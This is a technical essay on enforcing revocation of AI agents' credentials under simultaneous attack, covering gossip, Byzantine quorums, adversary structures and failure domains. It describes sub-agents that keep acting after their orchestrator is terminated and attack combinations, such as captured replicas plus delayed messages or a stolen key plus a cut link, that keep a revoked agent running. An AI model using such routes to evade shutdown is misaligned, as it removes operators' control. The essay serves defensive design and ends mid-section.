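# Distributed trust and gossip-based revocation under simultaneous attack: what can be guaranteed for autonomous systems

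## Agents, credentials, revocation and gossip

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools with little human direction. It can edit files, query databases, spend money and start other agents. To act on a system with restricted access, it presents a credential, which is signed data that proves it has permission. Revocation withdraws that permission before it expires.

Revoking an agent's access on a single computer can be as simple as deleting an entry. Large deployments are harder because the revocation has to reach every place where the agent can act. An attacker who wants the agent to keep working can target the service that issues the revocation, the network that carries it, or the machines that should enforce it. A simultaneous attack hits several of these within one period, before anyone repairs any of them. Computer scientists have two old tools for this. Distributed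 trust splits a power among several machines, so that an attacker who captures one doesn't gain that power. Gossip spreads a message by having each machine pass it to a few others, which do the same.

### Stopping the orchestrator leaves its sub-agents running

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents to patch a production codebase. Each sub-agent holds a one-hour credential with write access to the repositories and to the systems that build and deploy the code. Midway through, the orchestrating agent begins to produce patches with security flaws, and the operator terminates it. The sub-agents keep pushing commits and deploying bad code until their credentials expire, because terminating the orchestrator does not invalidate those credentials.

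That case is hypothetical, but Deochake also ran a small version of it. Five worker agents built on the language model GPT-4o-mini made continuous tool calls in a sandbox. After Deochake killed their orchestrator, they made another 175 calls in 44.7 seconds and still had 3,555 seconds left on their credentials, enough for roughly 14,000 more calls at that pace. GPT-4o-mini is an old and weak model, but that hardly matters here, because the workers could keep going as long as their credentials were valid.

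The obvious remedy is for an orchestrator that shuts down to tell its sub-agents to shut down too. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend this, under the name of recursive shutdown, in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework written for the Australian government. It is a sensible default, but it works only if the orchestrator can still send the signal and the receiving software acts on it. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls in several agent frameworks and finds them mostly cooperative. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, has no stop command, only limits on time and on the number of steps.

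An operator can kill a process by force, but Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that its exit establishes only that this one process has ended. Its authority may already have passed to remote tasks, queues and other credentials. A stop that does not depend on the agent's cooperation therefore has to act where the agent's actions take effect.

### One credential, from issue to withdrawal

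Suppose an authority signs a grant that lets agent 17 write to a certain code repository until 15:00. Anyone who has the authority's public key can verify that the grant is genuine without contacting the authority. This is convenient, but if the operator decides at 14:30 to withdraw the grant, the signature will still be valid at 14:59.

Agent 17 now starts agent 18 and gives it write access to one directory. This is delegation, in which an agent or person passes some of its permissions to another agent. A well-designed credential allows each delegation to narrow those permissions but never widen them. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a proposal for containing chains of agents, describes this control as ensuring that a child does not receive a broader scope than its parent. Agent 18 can then prove its right to write to the directory by showing two signed links, one from the authority to agent 17 and one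 from agent 17 to agent 18.

When agent 18 tries to write a file, a gateway (some papers call it a verifier) checks the agent's credential and allows or refuses the action. The gateway checks both signatures, the scope and the expiry time, and searches its recorded revocations for either link. Reid and colleagues want this check at every privileged action, and again after delays, retries and handoffs, because a single check at the start of a long task is weak evidence that the credential is still valid hours later.

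At 14:10 the operator decides that agent 18 must stop. *VERA* (2026), a revocation scheme for agents that work across several organisations, requires the revocation to name the delegation link rather than the whole credential or everything beneath it. Withdrawing the link from agent 17 to agent 18 stops agent 18 and leaves agent 17 working, but any authority agent 18 holds from a second parent survives. *VERA* also requires the checking party to decide from signed evidence it already holds. This removes the need to call headquarters at every action, but makes its decisions depend on how recent that evidence is.

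A gateway can hold out-of-date information for several reasons. It may check only the expiry time, in which case it accepts agent 18 until 15:00. It may download a list of revoked credentials periodically and rely on the last copy. Or it may query an online service but reuse each answer for a few minutes to save traffic. Deochake puts the delay at 15 to 60 minutes for access tokens under OAuth 2.0, the common web standard for delegated access, and at hours to days for the revocation lists and status queries that web certificates use. Published status lists reduce the delay to seconds or minutes, provided the gateway can fetch them. If an attacker cuts the gateway off from the network, the delay has no limit. The exposure window is the longest time a gateway can keep accepting an agent after its revocation, and most of the design effort in this field goes into shortening this window and proving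 how long it can last.

Some actions complete after revocation for reasons unrelated to stale records. Zhu and Wang describe a task that has placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the credential and sees the process exit. A remote worker then picks up the message and turns the reservation into a completed action, without the credential being presented to any gateway again. A guarantee about gateways can cover only mediated actions, which are those that can take effect only through a gateway.

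### Gossip with four machines

Suppose gateway A receives an order to withdraw agent 18, and A knows three other gateways, B, C and D. In the first round, A sends the order to B and C. In the second, B and C each forward it to D. After two rounds all four gateways have the order, as in a small illustration for a group of agents in *Revisiting Gossip Protocols* (Habiba and Khan, 2025). The duplicate delivery to D is deliberate, because D would still have received the order from B if C had failed or been under an attacker's control.

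In real protocols, machines choose recipients at random and keep sending. *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI* (Khan, Habiba and Khan, 2025) distinguishes push, where a machine sends news to its peers, from pull, where a machine asks a peer for whatever it lacks. Many systems do both. Machines can also periodically compare their full records and fill any gaps. Gossip needs no coordinator, puts little load on each machine, and reaches every machine in a time that grows only with the logarithm of their number. The databases Cassandra and Dynamo use gossip for these reasons.

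Habiba and Khan warn that gossip spreads false information as readily as true information. For revocation, signatures partly address this problem. Each gateway checks the signatures on the revocation order, so a captured machine along the way cannot forge or alter a revocation. Signatures cannot stop that machine from refusing to pass one on.

### Kinds of promise, kinds of failure, kinds of network

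Engineers sort promises about distributed systems into two classes, a distinction Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977. A safety property is a promise that something bad never happens, for example that no gateway accepts agent 18 more than a minute after its revocation. A liveness property is a promise that something good eventually happens, for example that every gateway eventually receives the revocation order. A breach of safety occurs at a definite moment and cannot be undone. Liveness is too weak a promise for an operator with a rogue agent, because however long a gateway has gone without the order, it may still receive it later. Adding a deadline turns the promise into a safety property. "Every gateway receives the order within five seconds" sounds like a promise of delivery, but it is a safety property because it fails at a definite moment.

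In a crash fault, a machine stops working, as when a gateway loses power. A machine with a Byzantine fault can behave in any way, including giving different answers to different parties. For example, a captured server might report agent 18 as revoked to one gateway and as in good standing to another. Software bugs can produce the same behaviour, but under attack the designer has to assume that an attacker chooses the most damaging answer for each recipient.

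Timing is the remaining ingredient, and it comes in three standard models:

- A synchronous network delivers every message within a known time. Machines in one rack on a private switch come close. If the limit is 100 milliseconds each way and a machine that should answer at once has not done so after 200, it has failed.
- An asynchronous network delivers every message eventually, with no limit on the delay. A designer assumes this when an attacker can hold back traffic between two data centres for as long as the attacker likes.
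- A partially synchronous network has no dependable limit until some moment that nobody knows in advance, and keeps to one afterwards. A cloud network that a flood of junk traffic swamps for a while, and that then recovers, fits this model.

The choice matters because machines on an asynchronous network cannot tell a slow machine from a crashed one. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement on such a network if even one machine may crash. Many practical agreement protocols assume partial synchrony instead. They never produce contradictory decisions, even while message delays are unbounded, and they make progress once the delays become bounded.

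### Why tolerating two captured replicas takes seven

If one server issues all grants and revocations, an attacker needs to capture only that server. The usual defence is to run several copies, called replicas, that settle every decision by a Byzantine agreement protocol, which yields a single answer even if some replicas are Byzantine. Such a protocol needs at least 3f+1 replicas to tolerate f captured ones. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved this in 1980 for replicas that exchange unsigned messages. Signatures lower this minimum on a synchronous network, but Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer showed in 1988 that they do not lower it on a partially synchronous one.

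Suppose the attacker holds at most f of n replicas. Those f may stay silent, so a protocol that waits for more than n − f answers might wait forever. A quorum is therefore any group of n − f replicas, and any two quorums share at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f members. If the attacker held every shared member, those replicas could endorse one decision to one quorum and the opposite decision to the other, and both would be accepted. To prevent this, the overlap must be larger than f, so n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f. The smallest such n is 3f + 1.

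With 7 replicas and f = 2, a quorum has 5 members. Any two quorums share at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 replicas, and the attacker holds at most 2 of them. At least one shared replica is therefore honest, meaning it still follows the protocol and does not endorse two contradictory decisions. If the 2 captured replicas go silent, the 5 honest ones can still form a quorum.

Six replicas would not be enough. With quorums of 4, two quorums might share only the 2 captured replicas, so contradictory decisions could pass. Raising the quorum to 5 prevents this, but the captured pair can then block every decision by not responding.

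### A machine that receives nothing

Adding replicas does not help a gateway that the network does not reach. Suppose that from 14:00 onward an attacker blocks every connection between gateway G and the rest of the system, but agent 18 can still reach G. In one case the operator revokes agent 18 at 14:10, and in the other the operator does nothing. When agent 18 presents its credential at 14:20, G has the same stored data, clock reading and request in both cases, so it gives the same answer whatever rule it follows. Any rule that lets G accept agent 18 in the case without a revocation therefore also makes G accept it after the revocation.

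The argument holds for every protocol because it assumes nothing about how the other machines behave. Retransmitting messages does not avoid the problem either. Deochake simulated gossip among 100 agents, each forwarding messages to three fixed, randomly chosen peers. Messages could not reach about 11% of the agents, whatever the rate of packet loss, and the worst-placed agents missed all 200 rounds of messages. With five peers each, every agent was reachable, but that result applies to random networks, not to networks where an attacker deliberately cuts connections.

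G's only remaining option is to fail closed, which means refusing an action when it cannot confirm the authorization; to fail open is to allow it. If G refuses agent 18 after a certain period without news, it does so in both histories. This stops a bad agent without a revocation order, but it also stops agent 18 in the history in which it was doing legitimate work.

### The example deployment

A hypothetical company runs 200 agents behind 1,000 gateways. Its revocation authority, the service that issues grants, revocation orders and heartbeats, consists of 7 replicas. A heartbeat is a short signed statement, renewed regularly, that an agent's authority is still valid.

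| Part of the deployment | Value |
|---|---|
| Agents | 200 |
| Gateways | 1,000 |
| Replicas in the revocation authority | 7 |
| Captured replicas that agreement on grants tolerates | 2 |
| Signatures needed on a revocation order | 3 of 7 |
| Signatures needed on a heartbeat | 5 of 7 |
| Interval between heartbeats | 10 seconds |
| Time for which gateways accept a heartbeat | 30 seconds |
| Largest disagreement between clocks | 1 second |

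A Byzantine agreement protocol puts the grants in a single sequence, so all honest replicas hold the same record of who may do what. Revocation orders need fewer signatures than heartbeats because the company wants it to be easier to stop an agent than to keep it running, but two captured replicas still cannot produce a revocation order alone. The three timing figures match ones that Deochake uses, but the replicas sign the heartbeats here, while the parent agent signs them in Deochake's protocol.

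A guarantee about this deployment consists of assumptions, a promised event and a time limit. An example is "If the attacker holds at most 2 replicas and all clocks agree to within 1 second, every gateway refuses agent 18 within T seconds of its revocation." The task is then to find a T for which this is true, or to discover which further assumptions it needs. "Revocations propagate to all gateways" is inadequate because it has no deadline and leaves unclear whether it still holds when a replica is captured or a cable is cut.

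The limit also needs a starting point. Deochake's own bound starts when the operator shuts down the orchestrator, and Deochake notes that the time taken to detect the misbehaviour is extra. If the operator takes twenty minutes to notice that agent 18 is misbehaving, the exposure is twenty minutes plus T.

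## Stating what an attacker can do at the same time

A guarantee that holds only if the attacker controls at most 2 replicas and all clocks agree to within 1 second does not cover an attacker who captures two replicas and also turns back a gateway's clock by more than a second, and a real attacker could do both. A designer has to list which components an attacker might attack, what the attacker can do to each, and which of these attacks can happen together before deriving any time limit.

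### Seven targets and four powers

An attacker who can read a component learns what it stores or sends. One who can delay it holds back its messages for a while, and one who can silence it stops them altogether. Control is the Byzantine case, and it includes the other three powers. For the example deployment, a reasonable starting point looks like this:

| Target | What the attacker can do | Worst use of that power |
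|---|---|---|
| Authority replicas | Control at most 2 of the 7 | Confirm a revocation to the operator, then discard it |
| Gossip links | Read, delay or silence any link, but not alter a signed order | Keep a revocation order from a gateway |
| Clocks | Push clocks apart by at most 1 second | Make an old heartbeat look fresh |
| Gateways | Silence any gateway and control some | Let a revoked agent through |
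| Signing keys | Read the keys on captured replicas, and no others | Sign statements in those replicas' names |
| Monitoring that triggers revocation | Delay or silence it | Keep the operator from learning that an agent is misbehaving |
| Agents | Control all 200 | Keep acting, save old heartbeats, pass authority on |

These entries are assumptions, and some are optimistic. A company with poorly protected time servers cannot justify entering "1 second" in the row for clocks. If a gateway's clock is five minutes slow, an agent can keep using its last heartbeat for five extra minutes. A fast clock locks out agents in good standing. Deochake observes that corrections from network time servers usually push clocks forward, which is the safer direction. This makes ordinary drift less of a concern, but an attacker would choose to turn the clock back.

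Being able to read a signing key amounts to control, because anyone with a copy can sign whatever they like. When an operator shuts down a misbehaving parent agent, its heartbeats stop if its key is still safe. But an attacker who has copied the key can keep producing fresh heartbeats, and Deochake concedes that only a message telling the gateways to distrust the key can end this.

Agreement among replicas does not protect against reading either. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) point this out in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, which studies SAGA, a system in which a central service called the Provider registers agents and decides which other agents each one may contact. An agreement protocol controls what the Provider's replicas decide, but a captured replica can still leak everything it stores. The discarded revocation in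 the table is also one of their attacks. A captured Provider drops an owner's request to revoke an agent and returns a forged acknowledgement, so the owner has no reason to try again.

An attacker who controls a gateway can make it stop checking for revocations, so no revocation scheme works at that gateway. The guarantee must therefore be that every honest gateway refuses agent 18, which excludes actions through captured gateways. An attacker can also keep the agent running without violating the guarantee by silencing the monitoring, so that the operator never orders the revocation.

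### From a number to a list

The usual assumption is a threshold, under which the attacker captures at most f of the n components. This is simple, but it treats every group of f components as equally exposed and every larger group as safe. Malkhi and Reiter, in *Byzantine Quorum Systems* (1997), objected that break-ins are often related. Servers that are near each other, have the same administrators, or run the same hardware and software tend to be compromised together.

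A fail-prone system describes possible failures with a list of sets of servers instead of a single number. No set on the list contains another, and at least one set contains all the servers that are actually faulty. A threshold f is the special case in which the list holds every set of exactly f servers. For 7 servers and f = 2, the list holds all 21 pairs.

Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer arrived at the same idea independently while studying secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. Their adversary structure lists the sets of parties that an attacker may corrupt together, along with every subset of those sets. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) notes that a fail-prone system lists only the largest sets in an adversary structure.

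Whether a system can withstand a given list depends on how many of the list's sets it takes to cover every component. For example, if the replicas in set A go silent, the remaining ones must still be able to sign a revocation order. If the attacker captures set B, the replicas in B must not be able to sign one alone. If A and B together covered all the replicas, every replica outside A would belong to B, so the same replicas would have to be both able and unable to sign. Therefore, no two sets on the list may cover the whole system. If the list contains every set of f replicas out of n, this means n > 2f.

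Agreement on grants requires a stronger condition, because any two quorums must share an honest replica. If one quorum leaves out set A and another leaves out set B, they share only the replicas outside both sets. No set C on the list may contain all of those replicas, so no three sets on the list may together cover the whole system. Malkhi and Reiter proved that a Byzantine quorum system exists if and only if this condition holds. *Consensus Beyond Thresholds* (2020) notes that for a threshold it reduces to n > 3f, the rule that led to seven replicas. *Symmetry all the way down* (2026) still uses the general condition as the starting point for quorum systems.

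Both conditions also appear in Hirt and Maurer's *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*. The parties can compute safely against an attacker who only reads if and only if no two of the sets it could corrupt cover all the parties, and against an attacker who takes control if and only if no three do. *Span Programs and General Secure Multi-Party Computation* shows that if the parties may rely on cryptography, the no-two condition is enough even against an attacker who takes control. This result does not allow a smaller revocation authority, because agreement on a partially synchronous network needs the no-three condition even with signatures.

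Unsigned data would require still more servers, because a reader who cannot check a signature has to see the same value from a group of servers too large to be entirely faulty. Malkhi and Reiter showed that this is possible only if no four of the sets of servers that could be faulty together cover the whole system. If any f of the n servers could be faulty, the condition is n > 4f. The example deployment avoids this requirement because its grants and revocation orders are signed.

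### Seven replicas and one password

Suppose the company runs replicas 1, 2 and 3 in one cloud account and places replicas 4 to 7 with four unrelated providers. An attacker who steals that account's administrator password captures three replicas at once. The protocol assumes that at most two are captured (f = 2), so it has no defence against this. The quorums {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 3, 6, 7} share only captured replicas, so they can approve opposite decisions about the same grant. If the three captured replicas go silent instead, the remaining four cannot form a quorum of five. The three can also sign a revocation order against any agent in the company, since such an order needs three signatures.

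Raising the threshold to f = 3 would require 10 replicas, which is more than this danger calls for, because it protects against the capture of any three replicas, including 4, 5 and 6, which have nothing in common. If the company thinks that only one provider account will be compromised at a time, the accurate list of what an attacker can hold is {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5}, {6}, {7}. The three largest sets on the list cover only five of the seven replicas, so a quorum system exists. A quorum is either replicas 4 to 7 or any six replicas that leave out one of those four. Any two such quorums share an honest replica, whichever set the attacker holds. The seven replicas can therefore survive the capture of three, provided that those are the three in the shared account and no others are captured at the same time.

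Suppose replicas 4 and 5 turn out to share an administrator, and replicas 6 and 7 share another. The list becomes {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7}. Together these three sets cover every replica, so no choice of quorums works any more, although the description "7 replicas, tolerates 2" doesn't reveal the problem. The company would have to change where the replicas run or who runs them.

Hirt and Tschudi argue in *Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation* that lists describe real requirements better than thresholds do, particularly for small groups, but warn that a list can grow exponentially with the number of parties. Seven replicas have only 128 subsets, few enough for an engineer to check by hand. A thousand gateways have 2^1000 subsets, so the only practical description is a threshold or a short list of shared causes, such as data centres.

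*Tight Bounds on Channel Reliability via Generalized Quorum Systems (Extended Version)* (2025) allows a failure pattern to include broken channels as well as crashed machines. Storage and agreement remain possible in its model if the members of some write quorum can reach each other and some read quorum can reach them, even if only in one direction. The model covers machines that crash but not machines that send false messages, so the result does not carry over directly to captured replicas.

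### An attacker who moves on

The attacker described so far picks one set of machines and keeps it. In *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) considered an attacker who moves through a network like a computer virus. In each round the attacker infects some machines while the defenders clean others. The attacker can infect every machine over time, but never more than a fixed fraction at once. Ostrovsky and Yung showed that computation on a synchronous network can survive this with a polynomial amount of extra work.

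An *adaptive* attacker is weaker than a mobile one. It chooses targets along the way, but its budget is f targets for the whole run, as *Distributed CONGEST Algorithms against Mobile Adversaries* (2023) explains. A mobile attacker gets a new budget each time the defenders repair something.

In the example deployment, a mobile attacker could capture replicas 1 and 2 on Monday, copy their keys, and lose control of both machines when they are repaired that night. The attacker could then do the same with replicas 3 and 4 on Tuesday and replica 5 on Wednesday, never holding more than two replicas at once. If the repairs left the old keys in use, the attacker would now have five keys and could sign heartbeats for any agent without help. Repairs therefore have to replace secrets as well as software, a problem that gave rise to the field of proactive security.

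Repair must restore a machine's records as well as its software. *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* (2020) distinguishes earlier mobile-attacker models by whether a repaired machine can detect that it was infected. A replica that cannot may run clean software on a record from which the attacker has deleted agent 18's revocation. It will then vouch for agent 18 without detecting the error. It is safest to rebuild the replica's record from the other replicas at every repair, whether or not anyone suspects an infection.

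Ostrovsky and Yung assume that detection keeps pace with infection, and they call this reasonable in practice. It is the part of their model that fits a revocation authority least well. Laws and colleagues give a formula that shows why. In one of their defences, users send the Provider test requests to which they already know the right answer. With m tests in each cycle, δ seconds between cycles, a chance α that a captured Provider misbehaves on a given request and a chance q that a test catches the misbehaviour, the expected time to detection is

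δ / (1 − (1 − αq)^m).

With four perfect tests every 15 seconds, a Provider that cheats on 1% of requests goes undetected for a little over six minutes on average. This time grows without limit as α approaches zero, and an attacker who only copies a key never gives a wrong answer, so the tests cannot catch it. The formula also assumes that the Provider cannot tell test requests from real ones. The company should therefore rebuild replicas on a schedule, whether or not it detects cheating.

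### What counts as simultaneous

The term "simultaneous-attack adversary" appears to have no standard definition, and a 2026 arXiv search found none. The top result, *Distributed Attestation Revocation in Self-Sovereign Identity* (2022), presents a design for spreading revocations by gossip and illustrates the first gossip step with clients that are all honest and online. A workable definition can combine Malkhi and Reiter's lists with Ostrovsky and Yung's moving attacker, and add the four powers.

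An attack pattern specifies a set of components and the attacker's power over each, such as "control replicas 1 and 2, silence every link to gateway G, and control agent 18". The designer lists the patterns the system must withstand. A simultaneous-attack adversary with period P may attack any components, as long as everything it attacks within any interval of length P fits inside a single listed pattern. Attacks that begin within P of each other count as simultaneous, even if they are hours apart.

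P has to be at least as long as the longest time a captured component can go unrepaired plus the time for which the guarantee must hold. Suppose the operator revokes agent 18 at noon and the guarantee has to hold until 12:01. If the company rebuilds every component and replaces its keys at least once every 24 hours, any component the attacker holds during that minute was captured between noon the day before and 12:01. With P set to 24 hours and one minute, all these captures fit in one pattern, so a proof about that pattern covers the whole minute. If P were only one hour, an attacker could capture two replicas in the morning and two more in the afternoon and hold all four without violating the assumption.

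The drawback of this definition is that it covers only a single pattern at a time. If the list contains "control replicas 1 and 2" and, separately, "silence every link to gateway G", it does not cover an attacker who does both at once. The designer has to add the combination as its own pattern and prove the guarantee for it.

### What five designs for agents leave out

Five designs published in 2026 come with theorems or formal guarantees about the authority of AI agents. Four are Deochake's heartbeats, Zhu and Wang's certificates establishing that a revocation has taken effect, *VERA*'s revocation of single delegation links, and SAGA-BFT, in which Laws and colleagues protect SAGA with Byzantine agreement. The fifth, from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026), records agents' identities and permissions on a blockchain, a ledger that many machines keep by agreement.

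| Design | What the attacker may do | What has to stay out of the attacker's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat-bound credentials (Deochake) | Control the network and the software of every agent below the root authority | The root authority; parents' signing keys, held in secure hardware; the gateways' stored copies of the public keys; clocks, beyond a known error; the monitoring that stops the parent |
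| Root-scoped quiescence (Zhu and Wang) | Control the agents, replay messages, crash the coordinator, cut the network for any length of time | The gateways where actions take effect; the evidence that outside providers sign; the ledger of grants; the completeness of the list of paths to an action |
| Revocation of delegation links (*VERA*) | Try to forge a revocation, hide a delegation or roll back the log | The keys and honesty of the organisations that deploy agents; the delivery of each revocation to the party that checks it |
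| SAGA-BFT (Laws and colleagues) | Control f of 3f+1 database replicas and g of 3g+1 controller replicas | All the other replicas; any data that must stay private |
| Blockchain-based identity (Ramil and colleagues) | Watch all traffic, register agents, control f of at least 3f+1 ledger nodes | The agent's private key; the other ledger nodes; the checking party's access to finalised records |

All five also assume that nobody can break the underlying cryptography, but their assumptions otherwise have little in common. Deochake allows the attacker to cut every link, while *VERA* leaves delayed and suppressed revocations out of scope and proves its result only for revocations that a checking party has already seen. Laws and colleagues allow captured replicas in the authority, which Deochake excludes. They also set separate limits for the database and the controller, so their assumptions cover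 a joint attack that reaches both limits at once, though only an attack on the Provider.

Zhu and Wang state their premises most explicitly, listing nine for safety and two more for eventually reaching a result. Their procedure returns "indeterminate" instead of success when evidence is missing. Ramil and colleagues assume that a revocation takes effect when the ledger finalises it, not when the operator submits it, and their model does not settle the order of two transactions that are both still waiting. An attacker who can slow the ledger therefore lengthens the exposure without breaking any rule in the proof.

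### Two premises at once

A theorem guarantees nothing once one of its premises fails. Designers often have a fallback, but the fallback has premises of its own. Deochake's heartbeats keep working when an attacker cuts a gateway off from the network, because the gateway needs only a stored public key and a clock. If an attacker steals a parent's signing key, the fallback is to send the gateways a message withdrawing the key. An attacker who does both can keep forging fresh heartbeats indefinitely, because the withdrawal message never reaches the gateway.

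The other four theorems also do not cover an attacker who blocks a link and steals the right key. *VERA*'s theorem assumes that the deployers' keys are safe and that messages are delivered. Zhu and Wang's theorem assumes that nobody can forge signatures, and the theorem of Ramil and colleagues assumes that the agent's key stays secret. The guarantee for SAGA-BFT covers captured parts of the Provider, but not a key stolen from a user.

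Combining two designs does not automatically combine their guarantees. The example deployment uses heartbeats, which are meant to withstand a network cut, and has seven replicas sign them, which is meant to withstand the capture of two replicas. Suppose each honest replica signs heartbeats for agent 18 until it sees a revocation order against the agent.

An attacker who only delays messages cannot stop the agent's authority from running out. The revocation order carries the signatures of three honest replicas, which stop signing heartbeats. The other four may not have received the order, but they cannot produce a heartbeat on their own because it needs five signatures.

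An attacker who only captures replicas 1 and 2 also fails. Those two may sign the order together with honest replica 3 and then keep signing heartbeats. But replica 3 passes the order to replicas 4 to 7, and once they have it, only the captured pair still signs heartbeats.

Suppose the attacker has captured replicas 1 and 2 and can also delay messages. Replicas 1, 2 and 3 sign the order, and the operator, who sees three valid signatures, believes that agent 18 has been revoked. The attacker holds back every message that would tell replicas 4 to 7 about the order. Replicas 4, 5 and 6 therefore keep signing heartbeats in good faith, and replicas 1 and 2 bring the total to five signatures. Any gateway that has not received the order keeps accepting agent 18 for as long as the attacker can maintain the delay. The deployment passes if its designer lists "two captured replicas" and "delayed messages"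 only as separate patterns, but fails if the list includes the combination.

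## Placing trusted components so that they fail independently

The company's revocation authority works as designed while an attacker holds at most 2 of its 7 replicas, so an attacker would need to capture three. If all seven run the same program, one flaw in it may let the attacker capture them all with little more work than capturing one. A failure domain is a set of components that one cause can disable or capture together. Each replica belongs to several failure domains at once, because it may share its cloud with one replica, its operating system with another and its administrators with all six others.

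| What replicas may share | One event that could reach all of them |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider | An attacker or a dishonest employee takes over the provider's management system |
| Operating system | Someone finds an unknown flaw in its network code |
| Program code | One malformed message triggers the same bug in every copy |
| Administrators | A stolen laptop holds the logins to every machine |
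| Software updates | An attacker hides malicious code in an update |
| Identity provider | An attacker who controls the company's login service signs in as any administrator |
| Legal jurisdiction | A court orders the operators to hand over keys or switch machines off |
| Hardware maker | A processor flaw exposes the memory of every machine that uses it |

Some of these domains are as small as a single physical machine. Laws and colleagues point out that programs on the same machine in a cloud can spy on each other through shared hardware, so two replicas that happen to land on one machine are less independent than two on separate machines in the same cloud.

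### Spreading seven replicas over clouds

Suppose that an attacker who captures a cloud provider controls every replica there. If the company splits its seven replicas 3/2/2 over three providers, an attacker who captures the first provider controls three replicas, one more than the protocol tolerates. A 2/2/2/1 split over four providers survives the capture of any one provider but not of two, because any two hold at least three replicas. With one replica on each of seven providers, the authority survives the capture of any two.

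Choosing different quorums can sometimes compensate for an uneven placement, but not for having only three clouds. Agreement requires that no three of the sets of replicas an attacker might capture cover all the replicas, and three clouds always do, even with a hundred replicas. As with replicas, surviving the capture of f providers therefore takes at least 3f + 1 providers, or four for one capture and seven for two.

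An outage is less harmful than a capture, because offline replicas can't send false messages. But if the first cloud in the 3/2/2 split goes down, the authority can't approve new grants until that cloud returns.

### Outages that crossed regions and companies

On 12 June 2025 many Google Cloud services failed around the world. According to Google's incident report, engineers had added code two weeks earlier to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request has authorization and quota. They introduced it region by region, but this didn't expose the fault because nothing ran the faulty part until someone inserted a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied the policy to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed in all of them. Replicas in seven regions would therefore have been in one failure domain if they had to call a Google service.

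Cloudflare, a separate company that runs a delivery and security network, lost one of its storage services for about two and a half hours the same day. Part of that service depended on Google Cloud. Cloudflare's login product, Access, needed the storage and rejected identity-based logins during the outage. A customer who counted Google and Cloudflare as independent providers would have been mistaken, and an administrator who logged in through Access might have been unable to reach the revocation authority.

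Amazon Web Services had a different kind of failure on 19 and 20 October 2025, when two automated processes interfered with each other and emptied the address record of a database service in Northern Virginia. Amazon warned that global features that relied on the region, including updates to its permission system, might also be failing. An operator who stops agents by changing their cloud permissions might therefore have been unable to stop them. No attacker caused any of these outages, but attackers can learn from the incident reports.

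### One shared flaw against seven separate ones

If an attacker captures each of seven replicas independently with probability 1% in a given period, the chance of capturing exactly three is 35 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁴, because there are 35 ways to choose three replicas out of seven. Adding the much smaller chances of capturing four or more, the chance of capturing at least three is about 0.0034%, or 1 in 29,000.

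Suppose that all seven replicas also share a flaw that lets the attacker capture all of them, with probability 0.1% in the same period. That is about thirty times more likely than three separate captures. The total risk becomes 0.103%, nearly all of it from the shared flaw. Cutting each replica's chance of separate capture tenfold would only lower the total to 0.100%. Adding three more replicas, so that the authority tolerates three captures, would lower it by about the same amount.

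The effect of running different versions of the program depends on how many versions there are. The figures below assume that each version has a 0.1% chance of having its own flaw, independent of flaws in the others.

| Versions of the program on the seven replicas | Chance that the attacker captures three or more |
|---|---|
| One version on all seven | 0.103% |
| Two versions, split 4/3 | 0.203% |
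| Three versions, split 3/2/2 | 0.113% |
| Four versions, split 2/2/2/1 | 0.019% |
| Seven versions | 0.0045% |

Two versions are worse than one, because a flaw in either lets an attacker capture at least three replicas. A third version does not help either, since one version still runs on three replicas. Improvement starts at four versions. Most of the remaining risk then comes from a mixed attack, in which the attacker captures two replicas through a flaw in one version and a third separately.

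This table depends heavily on the assumption that flaws in different versions are independent, and there is good evidence against that assumption.

### Independently written programs share mistakes

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. This protects against bugs only if the teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this condition in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested 28th program.

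Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave the right answer 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed at once. Independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson traced neither error to the specification. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult, and students at both universities made the same errors.

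Diversity still helped. Based on the published counts, a single program picked at random failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while two picked at random failed together on about 13. That is a large improvement, though independent failures would have produced fewer than one. The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other problems. The benefit may be smaller against an attacker, because they drew their inputs at random, whereas an attacker searches for an input on which many programs fail and can use it repeatedly.

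Testing cannot establish independence for a particular system either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence where the required failure rates are extremely low. In the example deployment, if a period is one day, the company would need about 88,000 days (240 years) without a shared failure to be 95% confident that the daily probability of one is below 0.0034%, the figure for separate captures.

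### Flaws that cross operating systems

Operating systems are easier to diversify than the company's own code, because several mature ones already exist. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, examined reports in the US National Vulnerability Database from 1994 to 2011. They classified 2,270 flaws in 11 operating systems by hand and counted how many affected more than one system.

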